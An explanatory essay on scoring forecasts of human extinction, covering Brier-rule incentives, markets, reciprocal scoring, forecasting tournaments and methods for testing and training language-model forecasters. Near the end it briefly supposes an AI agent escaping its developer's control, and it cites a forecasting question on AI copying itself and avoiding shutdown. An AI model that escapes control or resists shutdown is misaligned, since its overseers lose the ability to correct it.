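Forecasting sites often use the Brier rule, which sets the penalty as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 30% receives a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule as long as somebody always scores the forecast.

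Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has probability p, and states q. If there is no catastrophe, somebody always marks the forecast. If there is one, somebody marks it with probability s. The expected penalty is:

L(q) = ps(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

When nobody marks the forecast, the result doesn't depend on q, so that case drops out. The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero:

−2ps(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 0

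q = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and s is 20%, a forecaster scores best on average by stating 2.2%. Out of 1,000 such questions, 900 end without a catastrophe and are scored. The other 100 end in catastrophe, and only 20 of those are scored. Catastrophes are therefore 20 of the 920 scored cases, and the rule rewards matching that share.

| True belief | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.01 | s = 0 |
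|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 1% | 0 |

This is the same formula as in the single-event model of the anthropic shadow, with the chance of a score in place of the chance of survival. Thomas's objection to the shadow doesn't apply here, because the forecaster already has a belief about p and is only choosing what to state, not trying to learn p from a record.

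Another proper rule would give the same q. A fixed penalty for unmarked forecasts could correct the ranking of policies A and B, but it wouldn't change q, because it doesn't depend on the number the forecaster states. The organisers could instead enter the penalty for a catastrophe, (1 − q)², in advance and replace it with q² if humanity survives. This formally makes s equal to 1, but it works only on forecasters who care about a score that nobody will be alive to read.

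An organiser who knew s, and knew that every forecaster was trying to maximise their score, could recover each forecaster's true belief. The best report multiplies the true odds by s, so the organiser would divide the stated odds by s. This fails when s is zero, because every belief then leads to the same report.

Honesty adds little to the expected penalty, though. If s is zero and p is 10%, stating 10% instead of zero adds 0.009. If p is 1%, honesty adds only 0.0001. By comparison, someone who answers 50% to everything gets a penalty of 0.25 per question.

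For the same reason, the Brier rule gives little reward for getting small probabilities right, even if the scoring is sure to survive. When the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected penalty for the error is 0.00008. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) consider a question on which the crowd says 5%. Someone who knew the event wouldn't happen and said 0% would beat the crowd by about a fortieth of the margin that good forecasters usually achieve. If the site averages those margins, that person would score better by skipping the question.

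### Metaculus's question on human extinction

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus earn points for accurate predictions. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) was posted there in November 2017 and closes on 2 January 2100. When 1,285 people had answered, the community forecast was 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered and the forecast was still 1%.

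One user commented, half joking, that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability. If humanity survived, this would earn the most points, and if it didn't, nobody would be interested in the result. The s = 0 column of the table shows this case.

Others thought the points were too remote to tempt anyone. One put the chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user will be alive at 1%, and the chance that such a user would still care at 15%. If these are independent, the chance of all three is about one in 11,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. The same person accepted that the temptation could be real on questions with nearer dates, and wasn't sure whether to discuss it publicly, since that might teach the trick to people who hadn't thought of it.

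This reply is convincing for 2100, but points that remote give people no more reason to research carefully than to lie. The forecast then depends on people who want to get it right for its own sake. Some of them may also be copying. One of Sempere and Lawsen, then a highly ranked Metaculus user, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by entering the community's forecast on every question. The 1,800 answers therefore probably represent far fewer independent opinions.

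It is hard to tell how much the missing score has lowered the 1% forecast. If users had cared only about points, they would all have entered the lowest number allowed, and the range of forecasts shows that many didn't. But a minority could still move the result. If a fifth of users enter the lowest number, the crowd's median falls to the 37.5th percentile of the other users' forecasts. Metaculus also had a forecast of 33% for a fall of at least a tenth in the human population within some five-year period before 2100. Most people would survive that, so somebody could score it. The gap between 33% and 1% might reflect what users believe, because killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth, but the two figures alone aren't enough to tell.

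### Bets that the winner couldn't collect

Markets have the same defect. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by a certain date, a buyer thinks this has probability p, and a winner could collect and spend the money with probability s. At price q, the ticket is worth buying only if ps(1 − q) > (1 − p)q, so the highest price worth paying is again ps / (ps + 1 − p). Since no one could collect after extinction, s is zero and so is that price, even if the buyer thinks extinction is very likely.

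Anyone who sells such a ticket for more than nothing profits in every world where money still matters, so the price should fall to zero. But the profit may take too long to be worth the wait. A trader who sets aside 99 cents until 2100 to earn one more cent gives up about $18, the amount the money would have grown to at 4% interest. A market price of 1% or 2% is therefore very weak evidence of what traders believe.

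One remedy is to pay out only if people survive. The creator of a small play-money market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe...*, promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. One trader asked how the market would resolve if its creator were dead by 2100. The market stood at 38%.

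A subtler problem is that only survivors will vote. Suppose the true risk was equally likely to be 50% or 2%, so the right forecast in advance was 26%. Survival makes the lower risk more probable, so experts who updated on having survived would estimate about 18%. To answer 26%, they would have to ignore what they had learned since 2023, which people find difficult.

Another remedy is to pay the worried person in advance, so that nobody has to collect winnings after extinction. Suppose the worried person puts the chance of extinction by 2035 at 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The sceptic pays the worried person $100 now, and the worried person promises to repay a larger sum in 2035 if humanity is still here. Leaving interest aside, the worried person expects to gain if the repayment is below $125, and the sceptic expects to gain if it is above $101. If they agree on $110, it seems that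 the worried person puts the chance of extinction above 9% and the sceptic puts it below.

The terms of this bet are hard to interpret because it is also a loan. With nine years of interest at 4%, both sides would accept a repayment between $144 and $178. If the sceptic also sees a 10% chance that the borrower will disappear or refuse to pay, the minimum rises to $160. A borrower who put the danger at 5% would offer at most $150, so the two would not bet despite an important disagreement. A deposit would protect the sceptic, but then the worried person couldn't spend the money before 2035. Somebody who would otherwise have to borrow at 10%, and repay $236, might agree to repay $170 without fearing extinction at all.

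Interest rates might reveal what lenders in general believe. If they think there is a chance h each year that nobody will be left to repay them, they will want a rate r such that:

(1 + r)(1 − h) = 1 + r₀

Here r₀ is the rate lenders would accept without the danger, and r is about r₀ + h when r₀ and h are small. If lenders shared the worried person's view, rates would be about 2.5 percentage points higher, which would be easy to notice. A 1% risk spread over the years to 2100 would add just over a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody could separate from the effects of inflation, growth and government borrowing.

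Even a large rise in interest rates would be ambiguous, because people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, which raises rates. Low rates are some evidence that lenders expect neither riches nor extinction soon. But someone who thinks lenders are wrong about extinction has little to gain from betting against them, because a bet on rising rates pays only if other people become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings.

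### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and pay each person for predicting another group's median forecast. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even if nobody could score the event itself.

The hope is that people who expect the other group to look for the truth will look for it too. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these can be stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that Anna always works hard, and that hard work would lead all three to the same figure,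 Bob and Charlie have to work hard too in order to win.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth θ, with weight α, and about being close to the average forecast f̄, with weight π, which depends on the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of two expectations:

f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(f̄)] / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster has one piece of unbiased evidence about θ. Their best guess about θ is therefore also their best guess about the average of everyone else's forecasts, so they report it. A bigger prize makes them work harder, which makes their evidence more precise.

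To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID-19 deaths in India and the temperature in Sydney. One random group could win $100 for accuracy, and another could win $100 for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The rest entered a lottery that did not depend on accuracy.

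| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

(The figures are medians in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.)

Both incentives improved on the lottery. They did not clearly differ on central forecasts, but when participants' high and low estimates were also included, scoring against outcomes did slightly better. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. Still, the panel members were competing for accuracy prizes, so participants who tried to match the panel were indirectly aiming at the truth, and nobody can give a panel that incentive when the question is human extinction.

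The second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. They had two weeks, and their prizes depended on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

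They were much less successful at predicting the number of deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since a team can misjudge the size of an epidemic and correctly judge which measures slow it down. Later research supported their low opinion of banning only large gatherings. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy. However, they were considering a stricter version than most American states used.

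The forecasts of deaths show that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Suppose everybody's evidence is wrong by the same amount, b. Each forecaster will predict that the other group's median is near θ + b, and will win a prize for predicting it correctly. Agreement is as likely with a large shared error as with none, so it can't be evidence about b. If the forecasters work harder, their forecasts will cluster more tightly around θ + b.

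Reciprocal scoring can also punish people for knowing more than others. To score well, a forecaster who has read an important article that the other group hasn't seen should ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams don't help much if everybody has read the same arguments and only a few have judged them correctly. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered admitted that they had sometimes misstated their beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

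In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring. They accept that the gains in knowledge might be modest and extend only one to five years ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, tried some of these ideas on a larger scale between June and October 2022. Its tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They forecast dozens of risks and related developments, argued about them in writing, and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments combined with accurate predictions of one another's forecasts. The medians come partly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

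| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for AI extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Ordinary scoring won't show who was right. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if AI kills everyone, and otherwise the superforecasters will get the better score, whichever figure was more reasonable in 2022. Survival would be evidence for the lower figure, but would favor it by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

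Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Someone who trusts reciprocal scoring might count this in favour of the lower figures. A simpler explanation is that people assume others think as they do. In a group where most estimates are low, a person with a low estimate would then predict the group well without knowing more about the danger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This fits the simpler explanation, but doesn't show whether those believers were wrong about AI.

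About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project might be more open than most to arguments about the end of the world.

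The format of the question can also affect forecasts. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities. But an effect a thousandth as large would still be far bigger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

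### Looking for questions that resolve sooner

If nobody can score a forecast of extinction, it might help to find an earlier event on which sceptics and worried forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried. The median sceptic initially gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (defined to include a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. After eight weeks the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

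The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

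Part of the reason is that the two sides disagreed more about how soon AI will transform the world than about how it will turn out. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a great loss of population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, so an observation in 2030 can hardly settle their disagreement.

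### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

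On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters missed by more:

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

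If these four events were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how quickly AI improved, so they count as somewhere between one and four independent surprises. The experts weren't better at judging technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

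The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it didn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risks. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, so a participant could do well by expecting little change. A forecaster who is good at spotting rare breaks in a trend would have had few chances to show it. Questions that resolve early also may not be typical of the rest. More questions will resolve in 2030, including some on the use of nuclear weapons and the arrival of advanced AI.

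### Forecasts of AI progress up to 2026

More recent results on AI point in the same direction as the four in the table. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what those leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

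The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

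Todd attributes many of these errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, which led Todd to make forecasts that often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, their many misses amount to a single mistake about the trend. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

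Some forecasts of the next year or so were also close. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents expected 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but AI scored 82%.

These results should raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk somewhat. In 2022 they said their 0.38% estimate would more than quadruple if artificial general intelligence or something equally transformative arrived by 2070. Someone who shared their views then and now thinks this is almost certain should put the risk above 1.5%, more than half of the experts' 3%. The remaining disagreement is largely about what such an AI would do and how well people would respond, and a mathematics score is very little evidence about either.

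## Calibration learned from questions that have resolved

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires questions with known answers, so it measures only conditional calibration, meaning calibration among questions that have resolved. A forecaster can be well calibrated on those questions and still be badly wrong about the rest.

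Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability to each of 1,000 events. When the forecasts are checked, 900 of the questions have resolved, and 45 of those events (5%) have happened. Anywhere from none to all of the other 100 events could happen, so the share for all 1,000 lies between 4.5% and 14.5%. If the 100 resemble the 900, about five more events will happen. That assumption is reasonable if the 100 questions are open only because their deadlines are later, but it is much harder to justify if they concern disasters that would stop anyone from resolving them.

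### What the resolved questions leave out

Forecasts of human extinction can only be checked if extinction hasn't happened, so the lowest forecast always looks best. To defend a forecast of 3%, a forecaster has to point to other kinds of events that were given a 3% chance and sometimes happened.

Other questions can resolve only one way before their deadline. "Will anyone use a nuclear weapon in war before 2050?" can resolve early as yes, but nobody can mark it as no until 2050. A researcher who collects resolved questions of this kind in 2030 will find only yeses. Waiting until the deadline removes this bias, but it doesn't solve the problem with extinction, which would leave nobody to record a yes.

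Even when both answers are possible and people can observe them promptly, there may be too few events to tell a small risk from a very small one. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent events, a critic thinks the true figure is 1%, and none of the events happens. The chance of this is 90% if the forecaster is right and 37% if the critic is, so the result favours the forecaster by only about 2.5 to one. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting either view below 5%, they would need 628 questions and a rule that rejects the forecaster's figure if three or more of the events happen. If the questions came in groups of ten, with the same answer to every question in a group, they would need about 6,280.

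The difference matters more over long periods. A risk of 0.1% every three months comes to about 26% by 2100, while a risk of 1% comes to about 95%. The outcomes of a hundred short-term questions are barely enough to tell the two risks apart.

### Testing language models on the past

Waiting for answers is slow, so researchers often test language models by backtesting. They take a model whose training data end at a certain date, ask it about later events and score its forecasts immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a story about a time traveller to explain one way this can go wrong. A traveller from 2035, who already knows the answer, asks someone to predict whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know yet that it was no.

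Real test questions have the same flaw. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the question could not have resolved as yes until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in existing datasets. Danny Halawi and colleagues had built one of these datasets from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early and needed no forecasting, including one that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. If a model normally has a Brier penalty of 0.20 and gets that 10% exactly right, its average falls to 0.18. Paleka and colleagues show that a model could exploit this, but they don't show that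 any model did.

Questions that researchers generate from news articles have a different bias, because news mostly reports things that happened. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model that recognises the style can guess yes. To measure such shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one news-based dataset and gave it no information about the events. It got up to 80% of the four-choice questions right, when guessing would have got 25%. On two-choice questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, it got 55% and 59% right, respectively.

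News also leaves out failures, as stock market records do. After a company closes early in 2025, few articles mention it, so few generated questions will be about its revenue that autumn. Yet someone in 2024 could sensibly have asked about that revenue, and the correct answer was zero.

Search engines can also reveal information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to those from before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently, although it became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A model tested this way on pandemics might look much better at forecasting than it is.

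The proposed remedy for the time traveller's problem is to keep only questions for which the tester could verify every possible answer by the time of the test. This would exclude the questions about Queen Elizabeth and Sudan. It would also exclude every question about human extinction, whatever its deadline, because nobody could verify a yes. Excluding a question like "Will humans go extinct before 2025?" is right, since anyone who hears it in 2026 can deduce the answer. But a test that follows this rule provides no direct evidence about how well a model forecasts extinction.

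Survival also affects the questions that remain. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next American presidential election is a toss-up, but answers every question about 2025 as if one party were certain to win. If that party wins, the forecaster will probably beat everyone who gave honest probabilities, but if it loses, they will do very badly. Betting the same way on there being no catastrophe doesn't put the forecaster's score at risk, because a catastrophe that ended the evaluation would also prevent the forecasts from being scored.

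### Questions written in advance

Researchers can avoid most of these leaks by fixing the questions before anyone knows the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. In late September and early October 2025, their AI agents read 2,500 news articles and company reports and drafted about 14,000 questions. Other agents kept the 1,499 they judged clear, difficult enough and possible to resolve. All were due to resolve by the end of 2025, and AI agents looked up the answers in January 2026. The events happened in 436 cases, or 29%.

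Since the agents had to write the questions without knowing what would make the news, the set includes hundreds of events that never took place. This revealed that the models commonly expected too many events, with average forecasts between 37% and 42%. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as no.

The test wasn't entirely prospective. The best system, Gemini 3 Pro, came out after the research stage finished, so it worked from notes that GPT-5 gathered in October, and its instructions gave a false date. Its Brier penalty was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5.

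Writing questions in advance doesn't make rare events more common. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions that resolved soon and whose answers weren't almost certain. This is sensible for comparing models, but it makes the set less likely to include catastrophes. They had planned to discard questions that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, and kept them only because there were so few of them.

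Wrong answers also make small probabilities harder to tell apart. A human expert checked 100 of the automated answers and found two that were wrong, one in each direction. If 2% of all answers are wrong, events with a true probability of 0.1% will seem to happen 2.1% of the time, and those with a true probability of 1% will seem to happen 3.0% of the time. Telling them apart would then take about 3,500 questions instead of 628. The expert also found three questions that had no valid answer. One depended on official data that nobody collected during a US government shutdown, a small and harmless example of an event that stopped the scoring.

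### Training on the answers

Developers now use resolved questions to train forecasting models as well as to test them. An early example, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), had a model write several forecasts for each question from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The researchers then trained the model to prefer forecasts closer to the outcome. If an event didn't happen, for instance, a forecast of 5% ranked above one of 10%. On questions that can only be scored as no, this training would push the forecast towards zero.

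In practice, developers leave such questions out, and the model has to extrapolate from the ones they keep. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a model on events "guaranteed to resolve" within days or weeks and discarded any whose outcome they couldn't establish with high confidence. They also limited the model's forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so it could not express a risk of one in a million.

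In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from about 248,000 news articles and kept only those that the source article settled by its publication date. They had to rewrite or remove more than 40% of the selected questions because the wording gave away the answer. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work, reports that training on the uncurated questions made the models worse.

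In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic trained a model on questions about whether an event would happen before a given date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search for evidence during training. They used only Polymarket questions priced between 10% and 90%, which excludes nearly everything that traders considered a remote risk.

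| Source | Training questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 | Calibration error on Metaculus questions fell from 0.22 to 0.10 |
| Chandak and colleagues | about 52,000 | A small model became competitive with much larger ones |
| Thinking Machines | about 10,000 | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where 100 is perfect foresight |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.13 |

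(Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.)

These gains can carry over to new kinds of question. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on generated questions, and it also improved on questions people wrote for Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues' model became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and science, which involve no forecasting. This is some reason to trust a trained model more than an untrained one on questions that nobody can score. But all of these tests had many answers that could be scored. The models may also have learned habits that suit short deadlines, such as expecting little to change within a month.

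Training on Brier penalties also does little to improve small probabilities, because they hardly affect the score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates has an average Brier penalty of about 0.149. Predicting every rare event perfectly would lower this to 0.125, while modest skill on the toss-ups would lower it to about 0.1.

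Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which dangers are serious. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals could become pope, and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others makes a more useful forecast but looks worse calibrated. Similarly, someone who gave every possible catastrophe the same average risk could be well calibrated without knowing which one to prevent.

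Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecasting model without using outcomes. Another AI model graded the forecaster's searches, use of evidence and reasons for each probability. The researchers argue that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning, since research runs with detected errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. That finding could also mean the errors they looked for don't matter much. Still, the best version's Brier penalty on 229 resolved questions fell from 0.192 to 0.151 during this stage of training.

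This method could in principle train a model on extinction questions, because grading doesn't require knowing the outcome. The model would learn to give probabilities of extinction that the grader rates as well supported. But Chai and colleagues could use only resolved questions to check that the grader's standards improve forecasts.

### Checking forecasts against one another

Forecasts can contradict one another even when nobody can score them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed testing models for such contradictions. For example, a model's probabilities that women will and won't hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 should add up to one, and a researcher can check today whether they do.

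*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall in a share price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either one, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bet on each part and against the combination would make about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked, whatever the price did.

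In a test of 15 models, those with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found a similar pattern within individual models. When a model's direct answer differed widely from the one implied by its answers about separate cases, its error was two to five times as large as when the two agreed. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign of error in forecasts that nobody can score.

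How closely a model's inconsistency tracks its forecasting accuracy depends on the check. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' inconsistency with their Brier penalties. One check tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, equals the probability of both. It had a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites. Another tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. It had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions from news articles. The paper also includes a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that people can compare models long before the answers are known.

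A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts didn't reliably improve in accuracy or on other consistency checks. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. Training on outcomes doesn't reliably remove contradictions either. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about Chandak and colleagues' model, training reduced most kinds of contradiction in forecasts for 2025 to 2028, but made contradictions between an event and its opposite 46% worse by the betting measure.

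Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both consistency and accuracy. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced contradictions by 82 to 90% and the Brier penalty by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the penalty fell by only 2.7%. Because the second model learned partly from resolved outcomes, nobody knows whether its revisions would improve forecasts of extinction.

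Consistency checks can catch a forecaster who gives extinction from AI 3% and extinction from any cause 1%, or who gives a higher probability to extinction by 2050 than by 2100. They can't show which number is wrong, and a consistent forecaster can give extinction any probability. To see why, take a consistent set of forecasts for the worlds in which humanity survives, and let e be the probability of extinction. For any event A:

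Pr(A and survival) = (1 − e) × Pr(A | survival)

The enlarged set is consistent whether e is 0.1% or 30%. If the danger lies mostly after 2050, e will hardly affect any forecast that resolves before then, so we can't use the scores to tell which value is right either.

### Precursors and conditional forecasts

Precursor questions ask about survivable events that would probably come before a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some AI agent will escape its developer's control for a week during the next year, and a 5% chance that such an escape would lead to catastrophe. Together these imply a 1% risk of catastrophe from such an escape. If the forecaster answers many precursor questions at 20% but the true rate is 40%, about 55 independent questions are enough to show the error, far fewer than the 628 needed for the very small risks.

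Such questions can show that a forecaster underestimates how often the early steps happen, but they provide much less evidence about the 5% estimate. Each escape that ends harmlessly is mild evidence that the estimate is too high, as in the near-miss calculations, but if the true figure is 50%, people may find out only when the catastrophe happens. Precursor questions also miss any catastrophe that happens in a way nobody wrote a question about.

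Forecasting smaller questions first can improve the forecast of a larger one. Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 of their questions, forecast those, and use the results to forecast the larger question. The Brier penalty fell from 0.141 to 0.132, though the improvement could be partly luck. All the larger questions were due to resolve by the end of the year, so the experiment doesn't show that subquestions help with a last step that nobody has seen.

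A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Forecasters can use conditional forecasts to find out whether their overall estimate fits their views about the evidence to come. Suppose someone puts extinction from AI at 2%. They also say that they would raise this to 10% if evaluators found certain dangerous abilities by 2030, which they consider 40% likely, and lower it to 1% otherwise. Those answers imply an overall risk of:

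0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

At least one of the four numbers must change. In 2030, other people can also check whether the forecaster moves to the figure they announced. If evaluators find the abilities and the forecaster still says 2%, the forecaster should be able to name something else they have learned since the announcement that justifies that figure. This check detects people who explain away evidence they had said would persuade them, but a forecaster who updates as promised could still have chosen the wrong initial numbers.

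Some conditional forecasts can be scored in full, such as whether a developer would regain control within a day if an agent escaped. They test beliefs about how people would cope, which precursor counts leave out. But if no agent escapes, the question is void. When the condition has a 2% chance of happening, the average penalty for a careless answer is a fiftieth of what it would be on an ordinary question.
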